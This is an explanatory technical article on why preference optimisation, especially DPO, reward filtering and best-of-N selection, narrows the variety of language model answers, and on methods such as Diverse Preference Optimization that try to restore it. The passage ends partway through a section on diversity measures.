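# Diversity versus quality in preference optimisation of language models

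## What do quality and diversity mean when a model is trained on preferences?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark which answer in each pair people (or a model standing in for people) prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This stage accounts for much of chat assistants' helpfulness and many of their refusals of harmful requests. It also tends to make their answers less varied. When users ask such a model the same open-ended question many times, it often repeats a few answers, although others would be just as good. Researchers call this diversity collapse, or mode collapse, and have developed several methods intended to reverse it without losing the quality gained in training.

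In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, ten times to invent a monster and a short backstory for a game in which a human child falls into a magical underground world. The monsters had names such as Hollow Echo, Hollow Glimmer and Glimmerwraith, and nearly all were glowing, see-through spirits born from the feelings of a lost child. The child was a girl called Lira in three answers and Elara in two. Any one of these answers would serve a game designer well enough, but the set is poor because a designer who asks again gets almost nothing new.

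In this example, each answer has its own quality, but diversity is a property of the whole set, and standard preference training scores answers one at a time.

### From text prediction to preference scores

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it continues a prompt as a document might and may not answer it. Developers turn it into an instruct model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The lost-child spirits came from the instruct version of Qwen3-4B. When Samuel and colleagues gave the base version the same request, it produced ten different creatures, including a serpent, a golem and a lich, though several of its answers began by adding further instructions to the prompt.

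Post-training needs a record of what people prefer. Judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, so the usual raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry rule, a statistical model of contests between two items. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item *i* has a hidden strength *p<sub>i</sub>*, and a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the form used for language models:

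$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A judge picks the higher-scoring answer with probability 73% when the score gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. When the gap is 0, the judge is equally likely to pick either answer, which is what "equally good" means under this rule. Because the probabilities depend only on the gap, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so scores are not comparable across prompts.

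A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\phi$ the network's adjustable weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the collected pairs. The loss falls as the network scores chosen answers further above rejected ones. How finely its scores can separate two good answers is a question of its own.

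### The DPO loss

The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning: the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ stands for the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model drifts from the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma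 and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and an unpenalised model can collapse onto single high-reward answers. In practice, the penalty mostly slows this collapse rather than preventing it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without the reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has a known best solution,

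$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ is very costly to estimate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry rule uses only their difference. It cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the pairs and the two models:

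$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. If it has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the expression inside the logarithm is already 0.80 with $\beta = 1$, and training pushes less hard on the pair than it did at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the expression is only 0.53, and the model has to move much further from the reference to reach 0.80.

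The DPO formula has no term for quality or diversity. It trains the model to favour whichever answer in a pair is labelled "chosen". That can be the answer with the higher reward, or it can be the more unusual one, whether or not that answer is any good. This is why Samuel and colleagues focus on how the pairs are built.

### Three ways to count differences

The simplest measures of diversity count words. One divides the number of different words in a set of answers by the total number of words, and n-gram versions do the same for short sequences of words. Another is the compression ratio, which is the size of a file containing all the answers divided by its size after compression. A high ratio means much repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) finds that the compression ratio is quick to compute and closely tracks most of the other word-based measures. It also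 warns that these scores are not comparable between texts of different lengths, because longer texts tend to look more repetitive.

A second group of measures tries to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together, and the usual distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Researchers most often report the average distance over all pairs. That average can mislead. Ten answers that form two tight clumps far apart have a respectable average distance, yet they contain two ideas. Marginal diversity, the measure that Samuel and colleagues use to build their pairs, looks at the nearest neighbour instead:

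$$D(r_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\, \mathrm{sim}\big(E(r_i), E(r_j)\big)$$

In this formula $r_i$ is an answer (no longer a reward), $E$ is the embedding model and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. An answer with a near-duplicate in the set scores close to zero, however far it is from the rest. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, give a more general reason to be cautious about averages. They varied the number of categories in a data set, how evenly the items were spread across them and how far apart the categories were, one at a time. Several alternatives did better than average pairwise distance on all three. Their data sets held 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not hold for ten answers to one prompt.

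The third approach counts only differences that would matter to a user. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as functionally different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this definition, a story retold with the same plot and new character names is the same answer. They labelled 1,000 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and the answer joins the first group it matches or starts a new one if it matches none. The number of groups among *k* answers is called distinct<sub>k</sub>. With *k* = 10, it averages 8.78 for the base version of Qwen3-4B and 2.56 for the instruct version.

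These measures can rank the same texts in opposite orders. Consider three answers that Samuel and colleagues print from a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they had asked to name one style of combat sports:

- (a) "One style of combat sports is Boxing."
- (b) "Boxing is a style of combat sport."
- (c) "One style of combat sports is Brazilian Jiu-Jitsu."

Answers (a) and (b) contain 9 different words out of 14, a ratio of 0.64, while answers (a) and (c) contain 9 out of 15, or 0.60. For two-word sequences, the ratios are 0.83 and 0.62. The first pair is more diverse by both measures, although it names one sport and the second pair names two. The mismatch also appears at a larger scale in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), where three embedding measures ranked different ways of making models collaborate in nearly the same order, but a count of distinct three-word sequences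 sometimes ranked them differently.

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked 105 pairs of answers as meaningfully different or not. Language models acting as judges came closest to the majority vote, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 once they were told which kind of difference matters for the type of task. Embedding distance correlated at 0.78, vocabulary at 0.63, NoveltyBench's classifier at 0.60 and compression at 0.28. The classifier did worst, at 0.13, on questions with several correct answers, though that figure rests on 15 pairs. Its accuracy on held-out pairs is 79% in the main text of the NoveltyBench paper and 71% in the appendix. A drop from 8.78 to 2.56 is far too large for such errors to explain, but a difference of a few tenths deserves little weight. The count is also loose in the monster example,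 where Samuel and colleagues tally six distinct answers among the instruct model's ten, which matches the number of different names rather than the number of ideas.

None of these counts measures whether the answers are good. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless, and proposes counting only different answers that pass a quality check. Preference-tuned models often look less diverse than base models when quality is ignored, but the same models score higher on this measure because many more of their answers are valid. Their valid programs still vary less than those of base models, so the collapse in diversity is real, but the gain in usable answers outweighs it.

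NoveltyBench has its own combined score for quality and diversity, which gives repeated answers no credit and discounts later answers, assuming a user asks for another with probability 0.8. Ten copies of an answer rated 8 out of 10 score about 1.8. Llama-3.2-1B produced more distinct answers than Gemma-2-2B (6.74 against 5.66) but had a lower combined score (2.81 against 4.63).

### What the quality and safety tests can see

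The reward score is the easiest measure of quality to obtain, and developers use it both to build training data and to check results. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a public test of 80 multi-turn questions in which a strong language model grades each answer from 1 to 10. In that study, such judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. However, they favour longer answers, and many change their verdict when the order of two answers is swapped.

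*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check without a judge, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Under the strict score, a prompt counts only if the answer obeys all of its instructions. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts from real users, and a model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024). AlpacaEval also reports a win rate against a baseline, but on more ordinary instructions. HarmBench tests safety by sending the model harmful requests, and its attack success rate is the share that the model carries out instead of refusing.

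The table gives the results of Samuel and colleagues for the two versions of Qwen3-4B.

| Test | What it measures | Answers per prompt | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | Functionally different answers, out of 10 | 10 | 8.78 | 2.56 |
| MTBench | Judge's grade, 1 to 10 | 1 | 5.48 | 7.45 |
| IFEval | Prompts with every instruction obeyed | 1 | 35% | 82% |
| Arena-Hard | Success against a baseline model | 1 | 0.195 | 0.288 |
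| HarmBench, direct requests | Attack success rate (lower is safer) | 1 | 41% | 4% |

Post-training improved four of the five scores. Only the test that draws ten answers showed the loss of diversity, and the others could not have shown it. For IFEval, Arena-Hard and HarmBench, the researchers switched off random sampling, so the model always gave its single most likely answer. A model with one good reply per prompt can get full marks on such tests. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point about accuracy and win rates in general in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. Reward models can't detect the loss either, because they score each answer without reference to the others. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% judged models on a single answer.

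### Which prompts should have varied answers

Repetition is a fault only when a prompt has several acceptable answers. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a model should answer "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" the same way every time, because only one answer is right. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers, so a model that always picks the same one has collapsed. They sort tasks into eight types and define useful variation separately for each. Answers to a mathematics problem may differ in method but not in result. Stories should differ in plot, setting or point of view, not just in vocabulary.

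Many requests call for consistency in some respects and variety in others. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and the refusal to suggest dangerous doses should stay the same across answers, but the range of treatments offered should be wide. In other cases, how much the answers should vary is open to dispute. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers that Zhang and colleagues print, while eight people named eight different cars. One person asked repeatedly would probably also name the same car each time, and the researchers leave open whether a model should behave like one person or like a group.

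Researchers have to settle such questions before training, when they choose the prompts. Samuel and colleagues took theirs from three categories of a public instruction set (open questions, brainstorming and creative writing). They advise against using their method on factual tasks, where rewarding different answers could teach a model to give wrong ones.

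## Why do reward optimisation and reward filtering leave fewer kinds of answer?

A model can end up repeating a few answers even when its training has worked. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under common settings, the training objective is highest when nearly all the probability is on a few answers, so more data or longer training would not bring the others back.

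### The best solution to the training objective

Rewriting the KL-penalised objective shows why $\pi^*$, the formula behind DPO, is its best solution. The prompt $x$ stays the same throughout, so the formulas here omit it. The reward and the penalty are both averages over the model's answers and combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

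Dividing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ by $Z$, its sum over all possible answers, gives $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big] + \beta\log Z$$

Training cannot change $Z$, because $Z$ depends only on the rewards and the reference model. The objective is therefore highest when the KL divergence is zero, its minimum, which happens when the model matches $\pi^*$ exactly.

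For any two answers, $Z$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds between the two answers before training. The second is the change that training makes.

### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and 60% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, $e$ raised to the reward gap equals the odds of preference, which are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The ratio formula raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$, so $\beta = 0.1$ gives $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The second answer, which 40% of people prefer, would then make up less than 2% of the model's output for that pair.

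*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows the odds for three preferences, again with equal starting probabilities.

| People who prefer the first answer | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 3,000 to 1 |
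| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 million to 1 | 10<sup>60</sup> to 1 |

These figures describe the ideal solution, and real training usually stops well short of it. They also depend on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

Slocum and colleagues extend the point to weak preferences, arguing that even if people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the trained model would use one of them nearly all the time. The table shows that this depends on $\beta$. A 52/48 split stays fairly even at $\beta = 0.1$, and one option takes over only towards the bottom of the usual range.

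At $\beta = 1$ the model would reproduce people's preferences in proportion. Developers use lower values because a $\beta$ that high also makes bad answers more likely. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a strong penalty (high $\beta$) spread probability over more of the high-reward answers but also left more on the low-reward ones.

Whether the amplification does harm depends on why people disagree. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. In that case, amplifying the majority preference cancels out individual mistakes. But people can also disagree because they hold different views. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and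 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the rewards reflect those shares and $\beta$ is 0.1, the first option ends up about 25,000 times as likely as the second. The formula treats both cases alike because it depends on the size of the reward gap, not its cause.

### Equally good answers keep their old odds

When two answers have exactly the same reward, the second factor in the ratio is one, so the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1, the ideal solution keeps the odds at 6 to 1 for every value of $\beta$. Such ties are common in mathematics and programming, where a checker often gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0. The ideal solution then leaves a rare correct method just as rare, relative to a common one, as it was in the reference model.

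However, the rare answer survives when both good answers get equal rewards. If all the other answers are much worse, the two good ones end up at about 86% and 14%, so the rare one is slightly more frequent than before. A small difference in score is the greater threat to the rare answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.1 for the common answer raises its odds over the rare one from 6:1 to about 16:1. The rare answer would need a lead of $\beta \log 6$, or 0.18, to become equally likely.

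GX-Chen and colleagues tested this balance in a simulation with two good answers. The common one had a reward of 0.75 and the rare one a reward of 1.0, and the logarithms of their reference probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that they become equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90$, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the trained model switched from the common answer to the rare one between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. Two answers are equally likely at only one value of $\beta$, and that value is different for every pair, so tuning $\beta$ cannot equalise good answers in general.

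The path to the solution matters too, especially when developers drop the KL penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified learner that picks among fixed outcomes and maximises average reward alone. The odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

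where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the current average. In the example above, let both good answers have a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The average is 0.7, so each good answer is 0.3 above it. The common answer gets an update of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the rare one an update of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. They drift apart although they are equally good, simply because the model samples one of them more often. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. The drift slows as the poor answers vanish, though, because the good answers are then barely better than average. A run that ends early may keep both.

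The explanation so far assumes that the reward reflects what people really value. Another account attributes the loss of variety to bias in the judgements themselves. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), annotators tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. The familiar answer would then have both a higher reference probability and a higher score. The two accounts are compatible because the ratio formula amplifies a bias in the scores just as it amplifies a real difference in quality.

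### Best-of-N selection and reward cut-offs

Developers can use a reward model to filter answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, either as the reply to the user or as training data.

Keeping the highest-scoring of N answers reduces variety by shifting probability towards the top-ranked answers. Suppose there are very many possible answers and no ties in score. An answer that scores higher than a share $u$ of what the model produces is selected only if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $N u^{N-1}$. With N = 16, an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, one that beats 90% of the others becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the ranking affects these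 probabilities, so a lead of a thousandth of a point has the same effect as a large lead if it gives the answer the same rank. Meaningless differences in score can therefore decide which answers are kept.

Best-of-N produces almost the same distribution of outputs as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the text is generated. Its simulations used random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs. For N from 1 to 1,000, the KL divergence between the two solutions never exceeded 0.01.

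The standard estimate of how far best-of-N moves a model from its reference is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.84 for N = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this can greatly overstate the true distance when N is large, because the formula keeps growing with N while the true distance levels off once the same answer is selected almost every time. A large estimate may therefore describe a model whose answers have almost no variety left.

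A reward cut-off has a milder effect. The developer trains on every answer above a fixed score, so passing answers keep their relative probabilities, as equally rewarded answers do. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret this filtering as approximating a target distribution that favours high-reward answers. Small score differences among passing answers do not add to the existing imbalance, but the cut-off does not correct that imbalance. Small samples can make it worse. If one kind of answer makes up 10% of those that pass, a batch of ten passing answers will contain none of that kind about 35% of the time.

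### Repeated rounds of filtering

Developers often train a model on its own filtered output, sample from the new model and filter again. A similar loop arises unintentionally when people post their favourite AI-generated images and later models train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived the long-run effect of such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

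In their model, each round draws K outputs and a person picks one, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. This extends the Bradley-Terry rule from two options to K. The next model trains only on the picks. When K is large, each round multiplies every output's probability by $e^{r(y)}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{t\,r(y)}$, the same factor as in the solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of mild selection are equivalent to one training run at $\beta = 0.1$, and a 60/40 preference again ends at 58 to 1.

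As the rounds continue, the spread of rewards shrinks to zero and only outputs with the highest reward remain. Outputs that tie exactly for the top would keep their original odds relative to one another, but such ties are rare when a reward model gives finely graded scores. A small K slows this narrowing, because no output can become more than K times as likely in a single round.

Ferbach and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round their image model generated 50,000 pictures and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test the reward was the classifier's confidence, whichever class it picked. The classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others.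 When the researchers mixed real photographs into every round, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

Like real data, alternating at random between different rewards can help preserve diversity. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) ran 30 rounds on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They chose from 500 new answers per round by helpfulness alone, by safety alone or by a random mix of the two. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are different, ended near 0.60 with the mix and between 0.47 and 0.49 with either reward alone. Selecting by one reward alone also made the answers worse on the other.

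The protection has limits. Falahati and colleagues prove that the model keeps several groups of outputs when different rewards favour clearly separate outputs. In their two-dimensional simulations, the groups merged into one compromise when those outputs were close together. The method does not protect variety within a group, and Distinct-2 measures wording rather than ideas. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds that people's tastes may shift towards what the models produce. It lists diversity collapse among the risks of that feedback and again finds that real data has a stabilising effect.

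### Pair-building rules that require a large gap

DPO has no separate filtering step, but someone has to choose its training pairs. The usual method is to sample about five answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether other pairings would work better. They sampled 200 answers per prompt and marked seven positions in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. They trained four starting models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, separately on each of the 21 possible pairings.

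The best results usually came from pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two below it. With this pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than with the usual recipe. When the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean, so that both answers were good, the win rate was only 34.63%. The training loss on these pairs hardly fell, and Xiao and colleagues suggest the model could not learn to tell the answers apart.

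This is strong evidence that models learn little about quality from close pairs. The researchers did not measure diversity, so this evidence does not show whether models could learn variety from them.

CuratorKIT, an open-source tool for preparing training data, turns the preference for wide gaps into a fixed rule (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The chosen answer must score above a threshold and the rejected answer below it. If both score above it, the tool drops the pair for "insufficient quality contrast". It tries to repair many other rejected items by rewriting them, but not these pairs, because a better answer would not widen the contrast. A diversity filter also removes a pair if its chosen answer nearly duplicates one already accepted. This reduces repetition in the data set but does not restore the discarded pairs of good answers.

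*DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes models that read text from images, uses a similar rule. When the better answer in a pair scores at least 900 out of 1,000, the rule keeps the pair only if the other answer scores at least 200 points lower. This removes no useful variety, since a page has one correct transcription. For stories or gift ideas, the same rule removes pairs in which two different answers are both good.

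Filtering can also remove most of the data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required gap from one point to five reduced the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

Keeping the close pairs would not solve the problem, because the DPO loss depends on the labels and not on the reward scores. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* points out that when training starts from the reference model, every pair has the same weight in the first update, whatever its reward gap. The loss on a pair also keeps falling as the model makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. If the label on a close pair comes from a tiny difference in reward, DPO will teach the model to favour one of two equally good answers. Discarding the pair avoids this, but for the model to learn variety from the pair, developers need some other basis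 for choosing the winner.

### Where in post-training the variety disappears

Early research focused on the reward stage. A 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, cited by Skobelev and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change diversity in instruction following. Newer work can examine each training stage separately because some developers now publish a copy of the model after each.

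Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 such copies of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. Two of the three series, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The Think series learns to reason at length before answering, from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, while the Instruct series learns from a broader mix of sources. The third series, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

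The table shows how the average embedding distance between answers changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value.

| Series | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In both full series, imitation caused the largest loss of diversity, before training used any preference pairs or reward scores. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also found that imitation alone reduced diversity. The longer Gemma-2-2B trained on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the less its answers, calculations and wording varied.

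DPO had a small effect in the Think series because little diversity was left for it to remove, so this result does not show that DPO is harmless. In the Instruct series, more diversity had survived, and DPO removed almost a quarter of the original amount. The Instruct series started from the Think model after its supervised stage, and training on broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine when the loss happens. The comparison supports this conclusion but does not prove it, because they did not vary the data while holding everything else fixed.

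In story writing, the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They also solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning on its own can keep variety without giving up quality. Olmo's reinforcement learning also used no KL penalty and rewarded things such as correct code, so the result gives little evidence about training against a reward model of human taste.

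Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on IFEval, between 57% and 64% on mathematics and 38% on one programming test. Under 10% remained on another programming test, HumanEval, so most of the apparent collapse there came from removing wrong programs. Stories cannot be checked for correctness in this way. Both full series won more than 97% of story comparisons with the base model, while the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

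### Some models vary too much

All these comparisons are with the base model, which may itself be more or less varied than people are. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people directly. Their collision ratio is the probability that two answers from the model match, divided by the probability that two answers from people match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the human group, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than people do.

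Four instruct models with 2 to 4 billion parameters answered questions from three large opinion surveys by choosing from the listed answers. Each prompt included a description of a demographic group. Three models' answers were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, came closest to the human level. On programming problems, both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than those of human programmers, while both Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike.

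In the programming comparison, the human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from programs that don't work.

Fine-tuning on human answers moved the models' variety towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. On the surveys, all four came within 10% of that level after roughly 3,000 examples, though smaller amounts first made Qwen3.5-2B's answers much more uniform. This was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the same stage that removed most of the variety from Olmo's Think series. But the examples came from thousands of people who disagreed with one another, whereas Olmo's came from two models.

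## How can a reward threshold let diversity choose the winning answer?

The usual method takes the answer with the highest reward as the winner and the one with the lowest reward as the loser. Lanchantin and colleagues propose Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which uses the reward only to sort answers into a good group and a bad group. It then uses a measure of diversity to choose the winner from the good group and the loser from the bad one.

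An answer whose reward score falls below the good group's threshold gets no credit for being different. Some limit is necessary because the most unusual answer in a batch is often one that ignores the question.

### From a batch of answers to a training pair

DivPO builds one pair for a prompt $x$ as follows:

1. The language model writes N answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Lanchantin and colleagues used 100 per prompt in one experiment and 32 in another.
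2. A reward model gives each answer a score $s_i$.
3. The developer picks a number $\rho$ (rho), which is a share of the distance between the lowest and highest scores in the batch. Answers within that distance of the highest score form the top set $Y_c$, and answers within that distance of the lowest score form the bottom set $Y_r$.
4. The most diverse answer in the top set becomes the chosen answer, and the least diverse answer in the bottom set becomes the rejected one.

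In symbols, with $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ for the highest and lowest scores:

$$Y_c = \{y_i : s_i \ge s_{\max} - \rho\,(s_{\max}-s_{\min})\}, \qquad Y_r = \{y_i : s_i \le s_{\min} + \rho\,(s_{\max}-s_{\min})\}$$

$$y_c = \arg\max_{y_i \in Y_c} \mathcal{D}(y_i, Y_c), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_{y_i \in Y_r} \mathcal{D}(y_i, Y_r)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures diversity by comparing an answer with the other members of its own set, not with the whole batch. DivPO doesn't use answers that fall between the two sets. When $\rho$ is close to zero, each set usually holds one answer and DivPO gives the same pair as the usual recipe. At $\rho = 0.5$, every answer belongs to one of the two sets.

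The model then trains on the pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, so a developer who already uses DPO has to change only the data. Lanchantin and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs a loss that works on pairs, which rules out reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO.

Rejecting the *least* diverse of the bad answers is safer because that answer is common as well as bad. Rejecting the most unusual one would train the model to avoid unusual text in general.

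### Three measures of how unusual an answer is

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three versions of $\mathcal{D}$. The simplest counts an answer as more diverse when the model assigns it a lower probability. This takes little compute and needs no comparison between answers. But an odd phrasing of a common idea is also improbable, so a clumsy sentence about boxing could pass for a new answer.

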